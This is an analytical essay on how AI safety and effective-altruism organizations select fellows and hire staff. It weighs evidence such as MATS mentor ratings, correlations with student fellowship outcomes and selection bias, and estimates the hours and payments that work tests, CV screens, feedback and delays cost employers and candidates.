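The ratings may be the weakest part of this evidence. Mentors' four scores tend to rise and fall together, whether because of a halo effect or because good researchers are good at all four things. MATS found that one factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in scores, compared with a little over 25% if the scores were unrelated. This implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of scores.

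MATS goes too far when it says that predicting the overall score is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four ratings. A second factor accounts for 21% to 23% of the variation, about twice what one would expect if the ratings shared only general quality. This factor could separate technical ability from engagement with AI safety, but MATS doesn't publish the numbers needed to check.

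Having two mentors rate the same fellow separately would help show whether the four scores measure different skills. If both gave high marks for execution and low marks for safety knowledge, for example, that would be evidence that they do. MATS averages the ratings of fellows who had more than one evaluation, so it probably has some of this data, but it hasn't published how well the mentors agreed.

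How to interpret the regressions also depends on how closely mentors agree. If two mentors' ratings correlated at 0.60, as researchers assume for supervisors' ratings, the reviewers' scores would explain about 20% of the variation in true performance, instead of 12%.

MATS also measures fellows' performance by having reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, a MATS report, compares these grades with mentors' ratings and finds rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, an average of about 0.13. If plan grades and ratings both measured the same underlying quality equally well, each would correlate only about 0.36 with it. The plan grades also had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published (−0.03 to 0.08).

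MATS prefers mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure. This is reasonable because a mentor has watched the fellow work for weeks, but the low agreement between the two measures doesn't show which is better. An employer that judged its selection process by research plans could reach a different conclusion from one that used supervisors' ratings of the same people.

Mentors may also look for different things in a fellow. According to MATS, streams working on interpretability (how models work internally) gave most weight to mathematics and research skills when they ranked applicants. Streams working on controlling and overseeing models gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Streams that test what models can do gave soft skills a negative weight.

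The composite score was a poor guide to the order in which MATS mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking with the applicants' composite scores, and the correlations for 25 streams run from −0.60 to 0.88. MATS concludes that streams vary substantially. But 18 of the streams ranked fewer than ten people, and correlations from samples that small are very erratic. If every stream had the same true correlation of 0.15, the results would be spread about as widely, so this comparison can't show that mentors disagree with one another.

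### Whether selection has improved

Before the ninth cohort, each MATS stream chose its own applicants. MATS added some central review in the ninth, and its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* tests whether mentors' average ratings changed.

| Cohort | Fellows | Average rating | Share rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
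| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS describes the ratings as remarkably stable, with no visible jump in the ninth cohort. The difference between the eighth and ninth cohorts was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it was about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This doesn't show that central review worked, because the ninth cohort had different mentors and projects, and MATS had to calculate that cohort's overall rating itself.

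The average rating could stay near 7.3 even if every cohort were better than the last, because mentors may compare fellows with others they have supervised recently.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, is confident that selection has improved. In a discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had consistently risen while the acceptance rate fell. A critic replied that the falling acceptance rate was part of the worry, because a program known for leading to good jobs attracts people who want the credential. The mentors' ratings did little to reassure the critic, who didn't think more machine learning skill was what the field needed.

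A fellow who was in both the fourth and eighth cohorts later made a similar complaint. They quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, as saying that half of fellows couldn't really explain at the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk. The fellow thought this was somewhat true, although most fellows they knew were very concerned about the risk. They thought the eighth cohort had fewer very weak people than the fourth, but also fewer who impressed them. They proposed a test, taken without internet or AI access, with questions such as why training might lead a system to seek power.

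Kidd defends the current emphasis, arguing that most mentors want people who can carry out research, and that these mentors think strategic judgment can be learned on the job. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he discusses types of researcher including "Iterators", who are good at running and refining experiments, and "Connectors", who link theory to experiments. He accepts that Connectors make up a smaller share of each cohort than before, but thinks there are more of them in total because the program has grown. He also expects mentors to value strategic understanding more as AI takes over some of the experimental work.

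Others in the discussion argued that someone can build good research tools without believing that AI threatens humanity. Critics answered that such a person has little reason to stay in safety research when other jobs pay more.

The two sides of this argument want to predict different things, so better prediction wouldn't settle it. MATS could still narrow the disagreement by publishing each cohort's average ratings for mission alignment and safety knowledge. If Habryka's criticism is right, those ratings should be low or falling, although a critic could fairly object that mentors who care mostly about execution aren't the best judges of these qualities.

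The fellow's impression about outstanding people raises a separate problem, which is that a cohort can have a higher average but a smaller share of outstanding people. Suppose one cohort's ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a later cohort's has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. About 4.8% of the earlier cohort would score above 2.5, but only 1.4% of the later one would. If a few people do most of the important work, the earlier selection was better. The actual spread of mentors' ratings was about the same in the sixth and ninth cohorts, but MATS has no comparable figures for the fourth.

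### What practitioners conclude from experience

Most employers judge their hiring methods by impression. For example, the research lead of Arcadia Impact's alignment team relied on his impressions when he ranked the team's work test and references above interviews. The test asked applicants to identify a gap in AI safety research, propose how to address it, and explain how they would get the results to people who need them.

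| Who | Trusted most | Trusted less | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Impact's team | Four-hour research proposal, references | Interviews | Seven hires |
| Managers interviewed by MATS | Having worked with the candidate, a trusted colleague's endorsement | Credentials, interviews, publications | 23 interviews |
| Open Philanthropy | Work tests | Résumés | Several years of hiring |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | Work tests, reasoning test | Application form | One hiring round for two jobs |

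All four groups put some form of demonstrated work ahead of formal credentials. Their agreement is some evidence that demonstrated work is the better predictor of performance, especially since meta-analyses also find that job-related selection methods predict it well. But the groups read each other's advice, so their views aren't fully independent. The Effective Altruism Foundation, for example, chose work tests partly because Open Philanthropy relied on them.

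Each organization also saw only how the people it selected went on to perform. Arcadia Impact tested 50 people and selected seven, and nobody has reported what happened to the other 43. Suppose that 40 of the 50 would have done well in the job. Seven people chosen at random would then all have done well about a fifth of the time, and the team would have had good reason to think its process worked.

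The managers who choose a candidate usually also judge that person's work later. A manager who remembers an excellent work test may attribute a slow first month to bad luck, but judge a colleague who tested less well more harshly for the same slow month. The test then appears to predict performance partly because the score influenced the manager's judgment.

People usually learn only by chance that a rejected candidate later succeeded. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post by a researcher on the team that became METR, describes several cases. OpenAI turned the writer down for internships twice without an interview. Beth Barnes, who led that team, thinks she probably missed the usual standard on the coding test for a boot camp she attended, and was nearly fired twice in earlier jobs. Scott Emmons was rejected for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible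 AI and later did his doctorate there. He says he doesn't stand out in interviews that require solving problems on the spot. These people all kept applying, and there is no count of those who gave up, so the cases can't show how often selection fails.

Barnes also felt very uncertain when she made hiring decisions herself, even after long work trials. She cared most about how fast people would improve, which was harder to assess than their current skill. Their performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them.

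In the same post, an anonymous senior researcher attempted a systematic check. They listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety, then rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

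An average change near zero means the first impressions weren't too high or too low overall, but it is little evidence of whether they put people in the right order. Most ratings were between 5 and 8. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.25, the correlation between them would be about 0.4, and if both had a standard deviation of 1, it would be only about 0.06. The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, so anything they already knew about how people had done may have made those impressions look more accurate than they were. Each impression followed one meeting, which provides much less evidence than an employer collects.

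### Two student fellowships

Two university groups have compared their admissions scores with later outcomes. Both ran introductory courses on effective altruism, so the results are only indirect evidence about research jobs.

The group at Yale scored applicants in interviews and admitted around 15 each time. It later ranked the participants by how involved they became, from dropping out of the course to running the group. In four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, the rank correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group concluded that its scoring had failed, and withdrew its advice that other groups should be selective.

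The 95% intervals were very wide, running from −0.37 to 0.69 for autumn 2019. Combining all four cohorts gives about −0.05, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.2, so a strong relationship among the people admitted is unlikely, though a modest one is still plausible. Readers pointed out that the group had studied only the people it chose. The group replied that it had admitted most of the people it interviewed in the two spring cohorts. That is a fair answer for those cohorts but less convincing for summer 2020, when the group interviewed 40 people.

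The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) scored applicants as they discussed a reading and two problems in groups of four to six, and combined these scores with marks for a written application. It admitted about 40% of applicants. The total score explained about 35% of the variation in a measure that combined discussion quality with involvement, and the group interview accounted for almost all of that. Weighting the interview and each of the five written criteria separately raised the share to 69%.

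This looks much better than Yale's result, but the sample was tiny. The group doesn't state how many fellows it analyzed, but the 35% share was significant only at the 10% level, which implies about ten fellows under the usual test. With ten people, six random scores would explain about 67% of the variation, so the 69% is almost no evidence that the scores predict performance.

The difference between the universities also depends on which outcome is compared. LSE's total score was unrelated to involvement, the only outcome Yale measured, but it predicted how well people took part in discussions. The interview was a discussion too, so this fits the general finding that tests resembling the job predict performance best. However, the organizers who scored the interviews may also have rated the later discussions, which would inflate the correlation.

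### What a sound study would need

An employer would have to decide what counts as good performance before looking at the data. For researchers, this could be separate ratings of execution and research taste after a year, from two colleagues who haven't seen the hiring scores. Comparing the colleagues' ratings would show how noisy they are, and hiding the scores would keep a good test result from influencing the ratings.

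The employer would also need to keep every candidate's score from every stage and record how each score affected the decision, so that an analyst can correct for selection. The best protection against selection bias is to let some people through regardless of their score. Yale's group did this in autumn 2020, when it ended up admitting everyone it interviewed, and said it could analyze the results later. A safety organization couldn't hire everyone, but it could choose randomly among candidates near the cutoff.

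Sample size is a harder problem. An employer needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. Range restriction lowers the correlation among those hired, to only about 0.21 even for the very good test in the earlier example. Detecting that takes about 175 hires, more than four times FAR.AI's staff of about 40. Small organizations would have to combine their data, which requires using the same work test or at least the same rating scale.

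Organizations can track rejected candidates fairly easily because papers and job titles are mostly public. These records can't replace a supervisor's rating, but they would show how many rejected candidates went on to do good research elsewhere. Organizations should get applicants' consent for this when they apply. Kairos, which runs AI safety programs, is building a database of participants and job applicants who consent to share their information, and it could be used for this tracking.

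MATS is closest to being able to run such a study. It has composite, research-taste and coding scores for its tenth cohort, and can compare all three with mentors' ratings of those fellows once the ratings are in. It should set the weights beforehand, using earlier cohorts where the data allow, and then report how well the weighted scores predict the new ratings. That would avoid the problem that makes its earlier regressions hard to interpret.

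## The order of the stages and what they cost

Most employers put the stages that take the fewest hours first, because they can count the hours each stage takes but don't know how much it improves the final choice.

### Which stage should come first

Suppose that stage A takes $c_A$ hours per candidate and rejects a share $f_A$ of them, that stage B takes $c_B$ hours and rejects $f_B$, and that these figures don't depend on the order. Starting with A costs $c_A + (1-f_A)\,c_B$ hours per applicant, and starting with B costs $c_B + (1-f_B)\,c_A$. A should therefore come first when

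$$\frac{f_A}{c_A} > \frac{f_B}{c_B}$$

which means that the stage that rejects the most people per hour goes first.

In the engineering hiring round described earlier, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) rejected 6% of candidates after a screening interview, then 77% of those who did a trial task. CEA estimates that across its jobs a screening interview takes a candidate about half an hour and a trial task about an hour. On those figures, the interview screened out 12% of candidates per hour of their time and the task 77%, so the task should have come first. That order would have cut the total time spent by the 48 people interviewed from about 69 hours to about 54. CEA may still have had a good reason to interview first, since candidates can then ask about the job before they work on a task.

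The rule is also flawed because it ignores which people a stage rejects. A lottery can reject any number of people in no time, so the rule would always put a lottery first.

In the discussion under *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's process probably rejected many people who would have been good at the job. A high score on its third test suggested a decent chance that someone would fit, but the team often learned almost nothing from a medium or low score. Advancing more people with those scores would have meant spending far more time on people who didn't fit.

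### Two plans for 200 applicants

Suppose a nonprofit has 200 applicants for one research post. It can give all of them a two-hour test, or read their CVs first and test the best 60. Reading a CV takes six minutes and grading a test takes half an hour. The later stages are the same in both plans. The last column shows the cost of paying candidates $50 an hour, about what the Arcadia Impact team paid for its research proposals.

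| Plan | Candidate hours | Staff hours | Payments to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 200 | 400 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Read CVs, then test 60 | 120 | 50 | $6,000 |

Testing everyone takes 50 more staff hours and 280 more candidate hours, but it avoids the risk that the CV screen rejects the person the nonprofit would have hired after testing everyone.

Rejecting the best person at the CV screen would do little harm, because the nonprofit would then hire someone who scored nearly as well. If the screen rejects the best person 40% of the time, the eventual hire performs on average about 0.08 standard deviations worse than under the longer plan. This estimate assumes that the test and later stages together have a validity of 0.47, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the screen is equally likely to reject any of the top scorers.

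To compare this loss with the hours, assume that a standard deviation of performance is worth 40% of an average employee's output, a common rule of thumb in personnel research, and that the person stays for two years, or about 3,600 working hours.

| Chance that the CV screen rejects the best person | Average loss (standard deviations) | Value of the loss in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 50 |
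| 40% | 0.08 | 120 |
| 55% | 0.13 | 190 |
| 70% (a lottery) | 0.20 | 290 |

If the nonprofit doesn't pay candidates for tests, testing everyone is worth the 50 extra staff hours once the CV screen rejects the best person more than about 20% of the time. If it does pay, the extra $14,000 is equivalent to another 140 staff hours at $100 an hour, and the break-even rejection rate rises to about 55%. If candidates' hours count as much as staff hours, testing everyone takes 330 extra hours, which is more than it gains even compared with choosing whom to test by lottery.

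A CV screen about as accurate as the MATS composite (AUC between 0.68 and 0.82) would reject roughly 22% to 45% of the people an employer wants if it kept the top 30% of applicants. On these assumptions, giving everyone an unpaid test is worthwhile for the employer only because the candidates put in most of the time.

Researchers may well differ more than the rule of thumb assumes, which would change the answer. If a standard deviation is worth 80% of average output, a paid test for everyone breaks even when the CV screen rejects the best person about a third of the time. Filling two posts from the same test also halves its cost per post, so the longer plan suits shared hiring rounds like Coefficient Giving's.

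A short exercise may be better than either plan. If all 200 applicants spend half an hour on a question that staff can mark in six minutes, the exercise replaces the CV reading without using more staff time. The applicants spend 100 hours in total, which costs $5,000 if the nonprofit pays them. If the exercise lowers the chance of rejecting the best person from 40% to 20%, the gain is worth about 70 working hours, compared with 50 for the payments. *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* makes a similar case for the Effective Altruism Foundation's reasoning test, as good value for the time both sides spend on it.

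### Hours in real hiring rounds

The staff hours in this example are realistic. *From job posting to hire* describes a round at a nonprofit that promotes effective giving, which hired three people from 424 applications. Its staff spent about 160 hours on the round, with 20 for designing the process, 40 for outreach and 100 for reviewing candidates. That is about 14 minutes of review per applicant, compared with 15 in the plan above that takes less staff time.

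Late stages can take up much of the candidates' total time even when few people reach them. At Giving What We Can, 24 people took the two-hour test (48 hours in total), and the five who passed each did an 11-hour trial (55 hours in total). In a CEA round for a product manager, 28 people had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had a longer interview and two did a work trial. By CEA's time estimates, the candidates spent about 88 hours in total, and the two finalists accounted for 40 of them.

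CEA estimated that applicants who passed the first reading of applications for its main jobs in 2021 and 2022 spent an average of 1.9 hours on the process. It assumed the length of each stage instead of measuring it, and left out the time people spent applying. Employers can easily underestimate that time. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter describing hiring at the nonprofit Charity Science first estimated that a CV and cover letter took one hour, then raised the estimate to three after others objected.

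### What candidates say

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* lists the hours its writer spent on 20 applications, none of which led to an offer. The total is about 300 hours. The median application took 10 hours, but five took 22 or more and account for nearly 60% of the total. The longest, for a research program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours, including 30 on a research proposal. Four other applicants told the writer they had spent between a day and several weeks on theirs.

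One commenter pointed out that the total was so high partly because the writer was a strong applicant and often got past the first filters. Even a well-ordered process takes the most time from people who nearly get the job. Another commenter, who got a place on the Oxford program, had logged at least 101 hours on applications in 2018. This was possible only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents who could offer a room.

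Five years later, a candidate using the pseudonym Ávila reported 18 rejections in *On failing to get EA jobs*, mostly for AI safety jobs and internships and mostly in the first round. Ávila asked employers to start with short applications and demand more time only as the field narrows, because an hours-long questionnaire wastes the time of the 90% who go no further. A research group had told applicants that it could take only 20 of 600. If each had spent 10 hours applying, applicants would have spent 300 hours for every place.

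Ávila also wanted employers to publish figures on past rounds, such as the share of successful applicants with a doctorate. A commenter objected that many employers ignore doctorates but still hire many people who have them, so the figure could discourage good applicants. Publishing the number of applicants and the pass rate at each stage would avoid that problem and still help people decide whether to apply. Ávila later added a note to the post saying that bad hiring practices weren't to blame for the failures. By June 2024, Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

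### The seven-hour test

In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (July 2025), a professional with 15 years' experience told recruiters from several organizations that a seven-hour paid test had made them less keen to apply for an exciting job. The test would take two free evenings or most of a weekend day. The questioner also cited research in which work tests predicted performance only slightly better than structured interviews. The newer estimates strengthen that point because they put structured interviews ahead, with a validity of 0.42 against 0.33 for work tests.

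Evan Vandermeer, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy, agreed that employers should keep asking whether they can shorten a test. He thought two hours might be enough for some jobs, while for others an employer might keep learning more until the seventh or eighth hour. He said Open Philanthropy would have dropped its longer tests if its hiring managers hadn't valued them. He didn't compare long and short tests, though an employer could easily do so by grading the first two hours of a long test separately.

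Longer tests should be somewhat more accurate. If a two-hour test has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a seven-hour test of the same kind a reliability of 0.78, which would raise a validity of 0.33 to about 0.41. But giving 60 people the seven-hour test instead of the two-hour one would take 300 more hours of their time. Giving it only to the ten best scorers on the two-hour test would add 70 hours.

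A manager at Wave, a mobile money company, wrote in the 2019 discussion that engineering candidates spent under 10 hours on four stages. A two-hour work sample removed most of them, and only finalists did a second sample of four to five hours. Another commenter replied that employers know how to test software engineers, whereas research jobs at young organizations have few precedents. This lack of precedent may justify a longer final test, but a short first test can still remove people who clearly can't do the work.

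Some employers are reducing the hours their hiring process takes. Zealley, Open Philanthropy's recruiting lead, said that candidates complained mainly about the length of the process and the lack of feedback, and that the organization now used one test instead of two where it could. Another participant suggested a yearly standard test whose results many employers could use. This would save a lot of repeated work, but a candidate who had a bad day could be marked down by every employer that used the results.

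### Payment

Paying for tests makes employers bear some of the burden they place on applicants. It also helps people without savings take part, which Muehlhauser gave as a reason for Open Philanthropy's payments. The applicant who posted in 2019 was paid in only four of 20 hiring processes, but might have been paid in more after getting further in the others.

Few employers publish their rates. The best list comes from a commenter who applied to several organizations in 2018:

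| Employer | Work | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, research | 18 to 22 hours in all | $1,100 |
| Open Philanthropy, operations | Test with a suggested length of two to eight hours | $24 an hour, for up to eight hours |
| Ought, an AI research nonprofit | About seven hours | $250 |
| MIRI, an AI safety research nonprofit | Tests of about four hours at its office | $120 |

The commenter spent about 70 hours on all the applications and earned $1,530, or $22 an hour, not counting a paid trial. A small nonprofit may struggle to pay for every test, and some people in the discussion thought payment should be the norm only for employers that can afford it. An employer that can't pay has more reason to test fewer people. Payment also didn't help the professional facing the seven-hour test, who valued the time more than the money.

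### Feedback

*Thank you for your time*, a post about job seekers' experiences, recommends giving feedback whenever possible, especially to people who have done several interviews or tests. Ávila would have settled for one sentence on the main reason for rejection, even if it hurt. According to *Why you might be getting rejected from junior operations*, many recruiters do give useful feedback, though often only after the first screen.

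GiveWell, the charity evaluator, gives candidates no evaluative feedback and tells them so during the process. Open Philanthropy's recruiters said that giving so many people individual feedback would take a huge amount of staff time, and that they were trying to give more general advice. Both policies make sense when rejecting hundreds of application forms, but not when rejecting finalists. In the example above, writing a five-minute note to each of the 59 tested candidates who don't get the job would take about five hours, a tenth of the staff time for the less time-consuming plan. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team*, someone who had hired contractors for CEA said giving feedback felt like relatively little work after finding and interviewing people.

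Feedback may not tell candidates much. The applicant who wrote the 2019 post got it for most jobs after reaching the final stage, and it was usually that the application was good enough but someone else's was better. That doesn't help anyone improve, but it does give them a reason to keep applying. 80,000 Hours makes the same point to job seekers, quoting someone who had turned down several qualified people for every person hired.

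### Delay and the candidates it loses

Grading and scheduling can stretch a hiring process over months even when it involves few hours of work. Suppose a strong candidate has a 5% chance each week of accepting another job. A six-week process would lose about 26% of such candidates, and a 12-week process about 46%. Candidates with the most offers would leave fastest.

Calum Richards, a recruiter at GiveWell, said in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* that hiring dedicated recruiters had made the organization much faster. It now rarely takes more than a week to reply at any stage, and sometimes decides on applications the same day. Only two or three of its Glassdoor interview reviews from the previous year and a half, about 10%, were negative, down from many more before. GiveWell had also started explaining the process better and writing warmer emails, so the better reviews may not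 be due to speed alone. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* blames slow hiring in that field on a lack of recruiting specialists, which leaves hiring to inexperienced staff who are unsure what a good candidate looks like and afraid of making mistakes.

Caution can make hiring take much longer. One manager in the 2019 discussion had made about 20 earlier hires, each taking a couple of weeks and 20 to 40 hours of work. The manager's first hire in effective altruism took eight months and hundreds of hours, mainly because the manager feared making a bad hire in a small community and the job was hard to define. Both offers went to people the manager had marked as favorites in early notes. The manager planned to move faster next time, but the early favorites may also have been judged more kindly later in the process.

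Employers can also shorten the hiring process by accepting applications for less time. The Effective Altruism Foundation found that a two-week application period was possible but not ideal. Ávila wanted fellowships to open earlier because many didn't decide until May, when American students were finishing the academic year and needed to know where they would live.

Nobody seems to have published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how many strong candidates alignment organizations lose to faster employers. In the 2025 discussion, a recruiter said candidates declined offers relatively rarely. All seven people who were offered CEA's main jobs in 2021 and 2022 accepted, though with only seven offers, the long-run rate could be as low as about 60%. Acceptance rates also leave out people who took another job during the hiring process or never applied. Zealley and Richards said it was very hard to find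 out how many people a reputation for slow hiring puts off. An employer could start by recording how many of its top test scorers withdraw before the final stage and asking them why.

Employers can save some of the hours by sharing results. Open Philanthropy let the applicant with the list of payments reuse two tests done for GiveWell, and later passed the applicant's name to CEA, with permission. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that people who narrowly miss one program could go straight to the second round of another. Ávila would agree to share a résumé for up to a year, but not test results or evaluations, so that one failure wouldn't affect applications to every other employer. Sharing only good results, with the candidate's consent, would save most of the hours without that risk.
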